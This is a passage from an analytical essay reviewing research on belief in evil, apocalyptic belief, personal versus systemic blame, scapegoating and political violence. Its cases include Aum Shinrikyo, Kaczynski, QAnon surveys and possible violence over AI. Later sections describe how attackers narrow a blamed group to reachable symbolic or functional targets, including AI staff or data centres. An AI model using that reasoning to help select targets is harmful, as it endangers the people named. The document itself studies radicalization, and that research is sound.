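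By this reasoning, dehumanization helps explain why an owner would poison villagers, and demonization helps explain why a villager might attack the owner. A person who attacks people they blame for a coming catastrophe is in the villager's position, so demonization matters more for the claim about catastrophe belief. However, the participants only imagined harming strangers, and real violence often has several motives. The Nazis, for example, thought they were defending Germany, and they also took their victims' property. *Dehumanization and mass violence* found that propagandists portrayed Jews as less and less capable of feeling in the years before the Holocaust. Once the mass killing had begun, they portrayed Jews as more capable of planning and acting, which the researchers thought might reflect demonization. But propaganda is evidence of what a government wanted people to believe, and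 the killers may have thought differently.

Moral violence does not always require demonization either. Some of Asahara's followers killed people whose souls they believed they were saving.

### Belief in evil people and support for violence

Campbell and Vollhardt (2014), in *Fighting the good fight*, ran four surveys to test whether people who believe in evil are more willing to support violence. They wrote new questions about whether evil people and groups exist and about "redemptive violence", the use of violence to rid the world of evil. Salon (2013) reported that the first survey had 349 online participants, about two-thirds of them women. In all four samples, people who believed more strongly in evil people and groups supported violent policies more and nonviolent ones less. Pacific Standard's *Should We Bomb Syria?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that belief in evil was the "strongest,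 most consistent predictor" of such attitudes in conflicts between groups.

In most cases, belief in redemptive violence accounted for the link. A villager may think the owner is evil but still believe that killing her would be wrong or useless. If he also believes that only violence can rid the valley of evil, he has a reason to approve of an attack. Some believers have hated their enemies without ever taking that second step. *Is Apocalyptic Imagination Killing Us?*, an essay by a Jesuit (Lewis, 2010), describes ancient believers who looked forward to God's vengeance but avoided violence themselves and even practised kindness. The biblical scholar Krister Stendahl called this "the perfection of hatred".

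Campbell and Vollhardt found that belief in evil still predicted support for violence after they controlled for right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for strong authority and conformity), religious fundamentalism, and the belief that the world is a dangerous place. This last belief is similar to belief in a coming catastrophe, but milder, so the result suggests that, of two people who feel equally threatened, the one who believes some people are evil will be more likely to approve of violence. The sense of danger may still have an effect of its own.

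People who disliked open questions and wanted firm answers tended to believe in evil. That dislike could also make a quick solution such as a military strike attractive to them, whether or not they thought anyone was evil. In Live Science's *Is Assad evil and why the answer matters*, the researchers acknowledged that their surveys left some uncertainty about what causes what. They pointed to other psychologists' experiments, in which labelling a person evil led participants to respond more punitively.

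The psychologists Webster and Saucier (2013) measured a similar idea, belief in "pure evil". Reynolds (2021), in *People who believe in pure evil support harsher punishments*, describes it as the belief that some individuals are inherently disposed to harm others on purpose, which is close to saying that the factory owner is evil. In five studies with more than 800 participants, Webster and Saucier found that people who held this belief were more supportive of the death penalty and pre-emptive military attacks. Those who believed in pure good tended to oppose torture. However, The Psychologist noted that a large military base nearby may have influenced the participants' attitudes.

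Religious belief is a poor guide to who believes in pure evil. According to PsyPost's *New research explores how belief in pure good and pure evil*, more devout Christians believed more strongly in pure good but no more strongly in pure evil, which Webster had not expected. According to *Measuring religious evil* (Clark et al., 2024), most studies of "religious evil" ask about the devil, hell and demons. A person can believe in all three without thinking that anyone alive is evil.

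*Demons are everywhere* tested whether people punish a criminal more severely because he seems evil or because they want revenge. Participants who read about a criminal who fitted the stereotype of an evil person recommended more prison time, opposed parole more and supported execution more than those who read about one who did not. The difference arose because they saw him as more wicked, evil and threatening, and stronger feelings of retribution did not account for it. In the factory case, villagers might punish the owner more severely if she had laughed at the funerals, even though the same number of people had died.

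All of these studies are about wars or punishments that a government would carry out. A villager who wants a court to sentence the owner to death accepts the court's authority, but one who attacks her at home does not. People who support war and execution may trust their government more, and so have less sympathy for private attacks. The surveys therefore show that people who believe in evil are more punitive, but not that they are more likely to attack someone.

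### Expecting the end without an enemy

A direct test of the claim would use separate questions about catastrophe, evil enemies and violence. Such questions are not hard to write. The questionnaire in *Contextual and Psychological Predictors of Militant Extremist Mindset in Youth* has six statements on the theme that "the present-day world is vile and miserable", which names no particular culprit, and ten separate statements about readiness to use violence. But the studies closest to a direct test each leave out one of these topics or mix two of them.

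Billet and his colleagues measured catastrophe belief in the most detail, using a questionnaire they developed in six pilot studies with 2,079 people (*End of world beliefs are common*). It covers how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a god or other supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad, but it has no question about whether anyone is evil.

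In the main study, each participant read about one randomly assigned type of global risk. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) lists nuclear war, pandemics and unregulated AI among the examples. Participants then said how severe the risk was and whether they would support extreme action against it. Beliefs about the end of the world still predicted their responses after the researchers controlled for conspiratorial thinking, religious fundamentalism and political conservatism, so a tendency to see hidden plotters does not explain the whole pattern.

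People who expect the end soon are more likely to support extreme action, which is evidence against the strictest version of the claim, that belief in catastrophe has no effect without an enemy. But IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports that "extreme action" included spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. Only overthrowing the government comes close to political violence, and we can't tell how many people would go that far from a measure that also includes public spending.

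Billet's team also found that people who thought the end would be a good thing were more supportive of extreme action against global risks. The researchers called this finding puzzling. Such people might be expected to let the end come, but perhaps some of them welcome upheaval of any kind.

### Fear and hatred in the same study

*Christian nationalism, apocalypticism, outgroup hate, and support for violent extremism* (2026) comes nearer to the claim because it measured fear of collapse, hatred of other groups and support for political violence in one survey of 1,300 white Americans. Christian nationalists, who want the United States to be an explicitly Christian country, endorse political violence more than other people do. The study proposed a chain of causes to explain this: Christian nationalists more often expect the country to collapse soon, this makes them feel threatened, the threat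 strengthens their hatred of other social groups, and the hatred makes violence seem normal. This chain accounted for close to 70% of the link between Christian nationalism and support for violence.

If the chain is right, catastrophe belief is dangerous largely because it helps people find an enemy. But the order of the steps came from theory, and the same figures could arise if people hated immigrants first and then concluded that a country with many immigrants was doomed. The study also counted people as apocalyptic if they expected collapse from "demographic" causes, and someone who expects that has already begun to blame a group of people. Hatred is also broader than demonization, because people can despise a group as stupid or inferior without thinking it evil.

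Some measures combine belief in a coming catastrophe with belief in a struggle between good and evil. The political scientist Djupe (2023) describes apocalypticism as the belief that the end times have arrived, that good is battling evil for dominion over the earth, and that humans can channel God's power. If people who scored high on such a measure approved of violence, researchers could not tell which of these beliefs was responsible.

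*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* describes an experiment that varied fear and the enemy's hostility separately. Researchers reminded some Israeli participants of death. Some participants read a speech in which Iranian leaders called for Israel's destruction, while others read more conciliatory remarks. The reminder of death increased support for a pre-emptive strike on Iran only among those who had read the hostile speech. This fits the claim that fear raises support for violence when there is a hostile enemy.

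But thinking about one's own death differs from expecting a catastrophe, and Israelis who read the hostile speech had a realistic reason to fear Iran even if they didn't think its leaders evil. Reminders of death have also proved unreliable as an experimental method. Many Labs 4, which repeated a well-known experiment of this type in many laboratories, found little sign of the original effect.

### The end times and a Satan-worshipping elite

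Wintemute's survey project includes both of the questions that a direct test needs. One asks whether chaos in America is evidence that we are living in "the end times". The other asks whether Satan-worshipping paedophiles who run a child-trafficking ring control the country's government, media and finance. That accusation comes from QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous internet posts in 2017, and it closely resembles the claim that the factory owner serves evil. Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, report these results from 12,947 people in 2022, 9,385 in 2023 and 8,896 in 2024:

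| Share of American adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly believe we are in "the end times" | 19.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Firmly believe in a Satan-worshipping elite | 8.8% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Firmly believe a "storm" will soon sweep away the elites | 9.8% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Firmly expect civil war in the next few years | 13.7% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Think violence usually or always justified for at least one listed political aim | 32.5% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
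| Think violence usually or always justified for political aims in general | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

"Firmly" here means that people agreed strongly or very strongly. These are separate totals. A direct test would compare approval of violence among people with different combinations of beliefs, and the survey has enough people for that. In 2024, 17.5% of adults firmly believed in the end times and 9.3% firmly believed in the Satan-worshipping elite, so at least 8.2% firmly believed in the first but not the second. That is roughly 700 people in the sample, though some of them may have partly believed in the elite.

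The totals also limit how many believers can approve of violence. In 2024, only 2.0% of adults thought violence was usually or always justified for political aims in general. Even if all of them firmly believed in the end times, they would make up about 11% of such believers, so at least 88% of those believers did not hold this view. By the same arithmetic, neither did at least 78% of firm believers in a Satan-worshipping elite. The totals don't rule out wide approval of violence for particular aims, such as returning Donald Trump to the presidency or stopping police violence, because the 26.2% of adults who approved of violence for at least one aim could in theory include every firm believer in the end times.

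Approval of violence also fell between 2022 and 2023, while the beliefs hardly changed. The share of people who approved of violence for at least one aim fell by about a fifth, and the share who firmly expected civil war fell by more than half. Belief in the end times fell only slightly, and belief in the Satan-worshipping elite stayed about the same. These beliefs may make some people more open to violence, but something else must have caused most of the drop. Wintemute and colleagues noted that 2022 was an election year and 2023 was not, and expected approval to rise again before the 2024 election, but it barely rose.

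The question about the end times mentions chaos in America, so people may agree with it mainly because they are unhappy with the country. Other surveys suggest that people mean different things by the end times, and that many who say we are living in them may not expect a catastrophe. *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* (2020) found that over a third of Americans thought they were living in the end times during the first coronavirus lockdowns. Wintemute's figure for 2024 is similar, at 40%, if it includes people who only "somewhat" agreed. But when the Pew Research Center asked what would come before Jesus returns, only 20% of adults said that the world would get worse until it reached a low point.

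Even a full comparison of these groups would have to allow for other differences between them. *The MAGA movement and political violence in 2024* found that 20.1% of Republicans in Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement firmly believed in the Satan-worshipping elite, against 6.8% of people in neither the movement nor the party. But 44.8% of these Republicans also wanted the government to declare America a Christian nation, against 9.0% of the others, and they scored much higher on racism. Haider-Markel, Vegter and Walker (2026), in *Christian Nationalism, Gun Owner Identity, and Support for Political Violence*, argue that researchers should study religious nationalism and gun culture together. Religious nationalism, racism or gun culture could each make people more favourable to violence, whether or not they believed in a Satan-worshipping elite.

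In *The revelations of Q*, Beyer and Herrberg (2023) separated good-and-evil thinking from beliefs about the end, but they studied support for QAnon and did not ask about violence. Using surveys from 2019 and 2020, they linked that support to three beliefs: that one's own religion holds the absolute truth, that the world divides clearly into good and evil, and that people can achieve salvation through politics. The belief about politics is closer to Wessinger's progressive millennialism than to fear of a catastrophe. Their results suggest that people who already divide the world into good and evil more easily accept a story that casts particular people as villains, in this case including Hillary Clinton and Nancy Pelosi.

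### Approving of violence and committing it

The United States has more than 250 million adults, so the 26.2% who approved of violence for at least one political aim represent over 65 million people. Almost none of them will ever attack anyone for a political reason. *The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality*, a study of people who harass scientists, argues that a negative attitude to science is unlikely to lead to harassment by itself. It therefore also considers personality and known risk factors for radicalization.

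In *Is a meaningless world easier to destroy?*, Snook, Kerry and colleagues (2026) asked activists about their own intentions, which are a step closer to behaviour. Across seven studies of general beliefs about the world, they found that activists who saw the world as less meaningful had stronger intentions to engage in violent extremism. This fits poorly with the idea that attackers see themselves as soldiers in a war between good and evil, because such a war would give the world meaning. Perhaps some people turn to violence out of despair and others out of zeal, in which case a questionnaire about belief in evil would miss those in despair.

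It could also miss people who think of violence as defence. Church Times' *Study identifies link between religious beliefs and violent extremism* (2026) describes research led by the University of St Andrews, which found that defensive extremism is far more common around the world than offensive extremism. A villager who believes that a factory is about to release a deadly dose of poison might attack it to save his family, even if he thinks the owner is merely careless. Someone who believed that an AI laboratory was about to cause human extinction could reason the same way without thinking its staff evil, though most people who fear AI are peaceful.

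## Blaming persons or blaming a system

The villagers who thought the factory owner careless, greedy or evil all blamed a person for poisoning their river. Another villager might blame competition between factories. Suppose ten factories along the river sell the same cloth at nearly the same price. Filters are so expensive that if only one factory bought them, it would go bankrupt, and the other nine would take its customers and go on polluting. Someone who knows this may conclude that competition would cause the river to be poisoned whoever owned the factories.

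Personal blame holds particular people responsible for a harm because of what they did, knew or wanted. Impersonal blame traces the harm to something without intentions, such as competition, a set of incentives or an economic system. Many cases are mixed. The ten owners may pollute because of competition that none of them can end alone, while three of them keep the pollution going by paying lobbyists to defeat a law that would make all ten buy filters. Accounts of AI risk that blame a race between companies can likewise be impersonal or mixed.

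A villager who has no idea why the fish are dying isn't blaming a system. One who blames "the factory owners" is blaming people, even if he can't name any of them. These distinctions matter because several experiments on blame compare a known wrongdoer with an unknown one, or a known cause with an unknown one, rather than a person with a system.

### Why protest movements name someone

In *Talking Politics*, the sociologist William Gamson (1992) asked what kind of political thinking leads people to act together. He compared media commentary with working people's conversations about affirmative action, nuclear power, struggling industries and the Arab-Israeli conflict, looking for three components of such thinking. The first is a sense of injustice, which involves moral indignation as well as judgment. It requires people to believe that "motivated human actors" bear some of the responsibility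 for the suffering. The second is agency, the belief that people like themselves can change things. The third is identity, a sense of who "we" are, usually in contrast to a "they" with different interests or values. Gamson argues that without an adversary, the target of action tends to remain an abstraction such as hunger, disease, poverty or war.

Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, quotes a later passage in which Gamson says that people who see abstract forces behind their suffering learn to accept it. If they blame the selfish or malicious acts of an identifiable group, he says, they will almost certainly become indignant. A villager who blames the owner may therefore be more likely to organize a march than a neighbour who blames competition. Polletta and Chen (2011), reviewing research on movements, likewise conclude that an effective message needs a clear "we"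 who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible for it.

Blaming only a system is gentler than blaming people, but it can hold a movement back by making waiting seem reasonable, as it did in the American campaign against slavery. Before the 1830s, according to historical work that Ketelaars cites, most campaigners assumed that slaveholders had inherited an evil system and would gradually end it. From 1830 abolitionists called slavery a national sin, spread graphic descriptions of its horrors and attacked the popular belief that slaveholders were good Christians.

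Gamson's account requires only that "they" be opponents whose policies or practices have to change. They need not be evil, so a movement can name people without demonizing them, as nearly all critics of AI companies do.

Ketelaars tested part of this account on 5,495 people who joined 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. She listed everyone and everything the organizers blamed in their leaflets, then checked how many demonstrators gave the same answer when asked in a questionnaire who or what was to blame. On average, 13% repeated an abstract cause, such as privatization or people's attitudes, 22% repeated a general culprit, such as banks or world leaders, and 35% repeated a specific one, such as a minister or a political party. These figures are adjusted for differences between countries and issues, and for whether the blame appeared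 in the demonstration's main slogan.

But she surveyed only people who had turned up, so the results show which accusations demonstrators shared, not which ones brought them out. A minister's name may also be easier to remember than an economic theory. And abstract blame did not keep people at home. In leaflets for protests against discrimination, abstract causes made up about 41% of everything blamed, more than for any other issue, and these were among the most visible demonstrations of the period. Gamson himself thought that blame was only part of the explanation, since people also stay away because protesting is a burden, because none of their friends are going or because they doubt it will work.

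The survey covered only nondisruptive demonstrations, to keep the interviewers safe, so it cannot show whether blaming a specific person leads to violence. But it shows that many people can blame a named politician and respond by demonstrating peacefully.

### Punishing a known wrongdoer

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people care more about an identified victim than about a "statistical" victim whom nobody has yet identified. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, asked whether the same is true of wrongdoers. Blanke and Twardawski (2024) describe the game used in that study in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. Each player could share money with a group, which benefited everyone, or keep it. Players who had shared could then spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who had not. They punished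 more severely when the researchers had identified the culprit, even though this told them nothing meaningful about that person. They also reported more anger at identified culprits, which accounted for the harsher punishment.

Several later studies found the opposite. Baron and Ritov expected people to punish identified offenders more, but their participants wanted to punish them less. In other experiments, people were more lenient towards offenders who had littered in a park or broken a contract if those offenders were identified. In three experiments on sexual harassment with almost 4,000 participants, people considered the accused more credible and less blameworthy when they knew the person's first name.

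Blanke and Twardawski think the results differ because victims and onlookers react differently. Victims are already angry about the harm, and knowing who did it gives them someone to be angry at. Onlookers who learn who the offender is may wonder why they did it and feel some sympathy. An earlier study by Kogut fits this explanation. People who imagined being the victim wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while those who took no side wanted to punish the identified one less. But the explanation had not yet been tested when Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews research plans in advance, accepted a plan for an experiment on it. The original effect for victims has also become doubtful. Blanke and Twardawski cite a 2024 reanalysis of earlier studies that found strong evidence against any average effect.

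Someone who expects to die in a catastrophe is more like a victim than an onlooker, although the harm has not happened yet. If Blanke and Twardawski are right, naming a company's director could make a frightened person angrier and an unworried newspaper reader more forgiving. But the unidentified player in the game was still a person who had kept the money, so the game did not test how people blame a system. To test that, researchers would have to tell the losing players that the rules of the game, rather than anyone's selfishness, had caused their loss.

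### Enemies and the feeling of control

Danger may be harder to bear when nobody is behind it. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* traces this idea to the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who suggested it in 1969. People can study an enemy and perhaps beat it, but they cannot reason with an earthquake or an epidemic, or frighten it off.

*An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) reports four studies of how people's sense of control relates to their beliefs about enemies. In the first, participants were reminded of scattered dangers such as natural disasters and airborne diseases. Those who generally felt little control over their lives then attributed more influence to a personal enemy over unrelated misfortunes, such as lost computer files or strange activity in a bank account. In the second, people whose sense of control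 was threatened believed more strongly that a political enemy had conspiratorial power. The third found that people were especially likely to attribute influence to an enemy when society seemed disordered. In the fourth, participants whose sense of control was threatened thought about an enemy whose power was unclear, and afterwards saw less risk around them and felt more in control.

These studies suggest that someone who learns of a danger nobody controls may respond by exaggerating an enemy's power. But believing an enemy is powerful is different from wanting to hurt him. If the belief itself restores a sense of control, it might make some people less inclined to act. Motro and Sullivan (2017) argue in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?* that earlier work neglected emotion, and that a threat's effect on people's sense of control also depends on how angry they are with the enemy.

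### Blaming oil companies for an unexplained disaster

In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), Rothschild, Landau and colleagues proposed that people put extra blame for a particular harm on a scapegoat either to feel less guilty about their own part in it or to regain a sense of control when it has no clear explanation.

In their first study, 114 people on an American university campus filled in questionnaires. One group read that everyday choices caused environmental destruction, then rated how often they drove when they could have walked, or used a dryer when they could have hung up their washing. A second group read that the destruction had "unknown sources" and rated how much control they had over droughts and tornadoes. A third answered neutral questions about their personalities. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment. The average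 rating was 4.53 in the first group, 4.66 in the second and 3.94 in the third. Guilt helped explain the higher ratings in the first group, and a weaker sense of control helped explain them in the second.

The people who answered questions about personality had read nothing about environmental harm, so the mere mention of it might have turned the others against oil companies. In the second study, all 61 participants therefore read the same description of climate change, but the article gave three different accounts of the cause. Participants then wrote a few sentences about something that made them feel like a good person, or about something they completely controlled. Finally, they rated how far international corporations deserved blame and punishment:

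| What the article blamed for climate change | After writing about being a good person | After writing about something they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans, the participants' own age group | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Unknown causes | 4.37 | 2.92 |
| Middle-aged Americans | 3.52 | 3.38 |

Participants who had read that the causes were unknown blamed corporations much less if they had first written about something they controlled. A brief reminder of control in an unrelated part of life seems to have removed the need for a scapegoat. But each average came from about ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed it considerably.

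In the third study, 64 students answered questions about either oil companies or the Amish, a religious farming community known for avoiding modern technology. Among students who had read that the causes of climate change were unknown, those asked about oil companies felt more control over their lives than those asked about the Amish (4.81 versus 4.11 on a six-point scale). The researchers take this to support the view that a satisfying scapegoat must look capable of having caused the harm. The students asked about oil companies also felt more guilt, which the researchers had not predicted.

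Calling oil companies scapegoats is debatable, since burning oil does contribute to climate change. The studies show that people can become more willing to blame them without new evidence against them, but they don't show that people ended up blaming them too much. No group read that an impersonal system was responsible. The article that blamed middle-aged Americans came closest, because it gave an explanation without identifying anyone in particular. Its readers blamed corporations less than readers given no explanation did, at least among those who had not written about control. An account of how competition leads to river pollution might also satisfy people's wish for an explanation, or it might explain the pollution well and still leave them feeling helpless.

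An impersonal account may also imply that everyone takes part in the harm. The villagers buy the cheap cloth, and people who worry about AI often use it. Rothschild, Landau and colleagues argue in *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group* (2013) that outrage at a third party can reduce guilt about harm done by one's own group. If so, telling people that "we are all to blame" could lead some to look for someone more to blame.

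### Why impersonal blame might reduce violence

The case for expecting less violence from people who blame a system can be set out in five premises:

1. People rarely attack someone whom they do not hold responsible for anything.
2. Someone who blames a system holds nobody in particular responsible.
3. People are less angry at a system than at a wrongdoer.
4. If a system causes the harm, killing one person within it will not stop the harm.
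5. People who accept an impersonal explanation do not go on looking for a culprit.

If all five are true, people who blame a system should attack other people less often than those who blame persons do.

The critics and defectors whom Aum Shinrikyo singled out fit the first premise, because Aum held them responsible for opposing or betraying it. But most of its victims were strangers who had done nothing to the group, such as the passengers on the Tokyo subway. Asahara's followers already thought that nearly everyone outside Aum deserved destruction, so having done nothing against it did not protect people.

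Blaming a system rules out blaming particular people only if the explanation is wholly impersonal. In the mixed case, the villagers know which three owners pay the lobbyists. Someone may also see anyone who works for a system as its representative. Theodore Kaczynski saw the scientists and executives he sent bombs to as representatives of the industrial order.

The evidence that people feel less anger when they blame a system than when they blame a person is indirect. Gamson's account predicts this difference, and Small and Loewenstein found more anger at an identified culprit than at an unidentified one, but neither work includes an experiment comparing the two kinds of blame. A calm person can still be dangerous, like the villager who attacks a factory only to save his family.

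Killing one of the ten owners would leave the other nine, and the dead owner's heir would face the same prices. This is a good practical argument against violence. For the same reason, a boycott of one factory would achieve little, while a law covering all ten could work. But the argument holds only if the attacker wants to end the harm permanently. Someone might instead hope to frighten the other owners, attract publicity or delay the harm by a few months. A person who believed extinction was very near might value even a short delay.

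The premise that people stop looking for a culprit has the least support. The experiments on enemies and scapegoats suggest that people who feel powerless tend to look for someone to blame. They also suggest that a sense of control helps, since people who remembered having control over something blamed corporations less. A villager who hears that competition is poisoning the river has something to do about it if he also hears that a law on filters would stop it, but not if he hears only that competition is unstoppable. Gamson would expect him to give up in the second case, and most people in his position probably would. But people can give up on petitions and elections without giving up on violence, and a few may then see no alternative to it.

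### When nobody can be held responsible

One argument from terrorism research is that impersonal harm can make violence more likely. It concerns the accountability gap, where a system causes harm and no single person can be shown to have made the decisive choice. For example, a computer program might stop a woman's disability benefit. Its designers chose the rules months earlier and had never heard of her. The head of the agency bought the program, a minister approved the budget, and a clerk reads her the result. Each of them contributed, but none decided to stop her payments.

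On this argument, her anger will not disappear because nobody made the decision. If she cannot find the person responsible, she may turn on the people, offices and equipment she can see in the system, starting with the clerk. The same could happen to a worker who loses his job to a machine when no executive singled him out, or to the relatives of someone killed in a drone strike that an operator had only twenty seconds to approve. People can have such grievances about their work, the state's use of power, or harm to themselves and those close to them, and one grievance may aggravate another.

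The danger is greatest when people also believe that lawful remedies have failed. Companies can introduce AI within months, while courts, regulators and retraining schemes may need years to respond. Meanwhile, people harmed by AI have nowhere to take their complaints, and a few may decide that violence is the only response left. They may choose targets who are easier to reach over those who are well protected.

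Fear of extinction is a special case, because the harm has not happened and there is nobody to avenge. Whether it moves people to violence depends on whether they find the danger credible and think institutions can still prevent it. An attacker who thought institutions could not prevent it might choose people or equipment whose loss would slow AI down, rather than symbols of the industry.

An accountability gap exists when no one is clearly responsible. It differs from what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the wrong person, a human operator who barely controlled the machine. The woman's case could involve both, since the clerk may take the blame when no one else can be held responsible.

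This is explicitly a theoretical framework. It draws on historical comparisons, studies of other protest movements and a few early incidents involving AI, most of them from North America and Western Europe. It does not test a hypothesis on a representative set of cases or forecast how often or when attacks will occur. It also has to explain why fewer than a handful of people have allegedly attacked anyone over AI when hundreds of millions may have these grievances. The proposed explanation is that grievances provide a setting in which other causes of radicalization can affect a few people. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to refute, because either peace or an attack would be consistent with it.

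Some of the historical comparisons also fit poorly. The murder of an American health insurer's chief executive in 2024 followed widespread anger at the insurance industry, but a chief executive has far more control over company policy than the benefits clerk has over the computer program. His case may show what happens when people can identify someone with power, which is closer to Gamson's view of indignation. The framework includes the idea that discontented people mobilize more readily when they can name a responsible target. Its distinctive claim, that people who can't name one will often find a substitute, needs evidence.

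If the claim is right, hiding who is responsible would be a poor way to protect anyone. The framework recommends clear lines of responsibility, human oversight of important decisions, audits and a working right of appeal. An official who could restore the woman's benefit would give her someone to hold accountable and a reason not to threaten the clerk. The framework also warns governments against treating critics of AI as extremists, because their concerns are often legitimate and because such treatment would confirm their suspicion that nobody will listen.

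### Attacking machines and buildings

People who blame a system may also destroy its machinery. In 1811 the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed the unregulated introduction of new machines, destroyed nearly a thousand knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign. In 2020 people who believed that 5G phone masts were spreading COVID-19 destroyed about ninety masts in the United Kingdom. Neither case is purely impersonal, because the knitting frames had owners and the rumours about 5G often included the claim that a powerful elite was hiding the truth.

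If impersonal blame only redirected attacks from people to equipment, it would probably save lives. The premises listed earlier concern only attacks on people, so attacks on machines would not refute them. But a villager who sets fire to a factory cannot be sure that it is empty, and someone who cuts the power to a data centre may also cut it to a hospital.

Most people who object to a data centre use lawful means. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, counted $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. Residents can object at a planning meeting without deciding whether to blame competition, the company or its director.

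### Choosing between the two predictions

The laboratory studies of blame cannot settle the matter, because the punishments in them were mild and legal, and so do not show whether anyone would be willing to commit a crime such as breaking a window. Players paid to reduce someone's winnings, and students circled a number to say that oil companies deserved punishment.

A better experiment would describe one frightening harm and vary only the explanation. Participants would read one of four accounts of a poisoned river: a greedy owner was to blame, competition was to blame and a law could stop it, competition was to blame and nothing could stop it, or nobody knew the cause. Researchers would then ask, without suggesting any names, who or what was to blame, and whether petitions, sabotage and attacks on people were acceptable. If impersonal blame calms people, those who read about competition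 should name fewer individuals and approve less of attacks than those who read about the owner. If people instead direct their anger at whoever is visible, those who read about competition should begin to name managers, guards or local officials, particularly if they read that nothing could be done. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether they still accepted the impersonal explanation or had come to blame particular people.

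Such an experiment would still measure approval rather than behaviour. Public agencies could provide evidence about behaviour if they introduced automated decisions at different times and recorded threats against their staff. The accountability gap predicts that threats against clerks will rise when a program takes over decisions, and fall again where claimants can reach a named official who can reverse them. If people instead accept that nobody meant them harm, threats should fall as soon as the program arrives. Researchers would have to compare cases with similar rates of refusal, since a program that refused more claims would anger more people whoever was to blame.

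The result might not apply to people who expect a catastrophe, because losing a benefit is different from fearing the end of the world. To study them, researchers would need to compare what attackers wrote about the cause of the danger, before choosing a victim, with what peaceful people who shared the fear wrote at the same time.

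## How a blamed group becomes a list of targets

Target identification is the process of narrowing a blamed category to a role, then to a named person, and finally to a person an attacker can reach. A villager who blames the textile industry for poisoning a river cannot attack the industry as a whole. He would first have to decide who represents it, perhaps the factory owners, then choose one owner, and then find a place where he could reach her.

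To move from blaming an industry to blaming its executives, a believer needs a theory about who keeps the industry going. To choose one executive, the believer may only need to have seen a name in the news, so fame can matter as much as perceived guilt. Who is finally attacked depends on opportunity, which helps explain why so many of Aum Shinrikyo's victims were obscure people even though its published list of enemies began with the emperor.

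Reporters, lawyers and protesters also go from criticizing an industry to naming people in it. A lawsuit has to name its defendant, and a news report that "someone at the factory" ignored the test results is incomplete. Lawyers and reporters name the factory's owner so that a court can question her, the public can judge her and she can answer. The same names could appear in a shareholder's lawsuit and in a list like the one that prosecutors say the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was carrying. The names alone are therefore little evidence of what someone means to do with them. Picketing outside a home is harder to judge, because it is often lawful but requires knowing where a person lives.

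Attackers choose a symbolic target for what it represents and a functional target because its loss would stop or delay something. A villager who attacks the most famous owner because her name is on the cloth has chosen a symbolic target, while one who attacks an engineer the factory cannot run without has chosen a functional one. Aum's gas attack on the judges in its land dispute was functional because they were about to rule. Many attacks are both, and an attacker may not know which he intends.

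### Kaczynski's system and the people he bombed

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, placed the blame almost entirely on a system, but his bombs killed three people and injured 23 over 17 years. In 1995 he demanded that newspapers publish his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and, according to Barnett's *20 Years Later*, threatened to keep killing if they refused. The Washington Post (1995) printed it that September.

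Much of the manifesto is impersonal. Kaczynski argues that nobody rationally controls how societies evolve, and that bureaucracies regulate people because technology requires it, not because officials are arrogant. He names the "industrial-technological system" as the real enemy and calls its immense power over nature evil. Scientists come across as shallow rather than wicked. He thinks most of them work for the satisfaction of setting a goal and reaching it, as stamp collectors do, rather than from curiosity or to help humanity.

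But he also writes that "technophiles" are taking everyone on a reckless ride into the unknown, and he sets ordinary people against a "power-holding elite" of politicians, scientists, executives and officials. He openly draws the line there for strategic reasons. He writes that one can blame advertisers for manipulating the public or blame the public for letting them, depending only on one's attitude, but that blaming the public is bad strategy. He also recommends a simplified version of his ideology for the "unthinking majority", because most people like to hear that one thing is all good and another all bad. His dualism therefore seems to have been partly a recruiting method.

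In a letter of April 1995, Kaczynski narrowed the blamed group to people in certain kinds of work. *Unabomber Propagating Anti-Industrial Ideas* reproduces the letter, in which he said his immediate goal was to destroy the worldwide industrial system. But The Independent quoted him as writing that "the people we are out to get" were scientists and engineers, especially in computing and genetics, and that he had nothing against scholars as such.

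He explained the connection in another letter, to David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whom he had injured in 1993. Gelernter had written a book about the future of computers, and Kaczynski accused him of excusing his research by calling the developments in the book inevitable. The Los Angeles Times' *Picture of Unabomber Begins to Emerge* (1995) quoted his reply that "They are inevitable only because techno-nerds like you make them inevitable." Kaczynski added that a thief could just as well call theft inevitable. He meant that a system runs on people's work, so whoever does the work is responsible for it. His argument shows how someone can blame a system and still hold its members responsible, though it is a weak case for punishing anyone and no case for killing them.

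The idea of a race between countries did not restrain him either. When the rival was Japan, he mocked the argument that a country that slows down will fall behind. He took it more seriously when the rivals were dictatorships, but concluded only that revolutionaries should attack the system in all countries at once.

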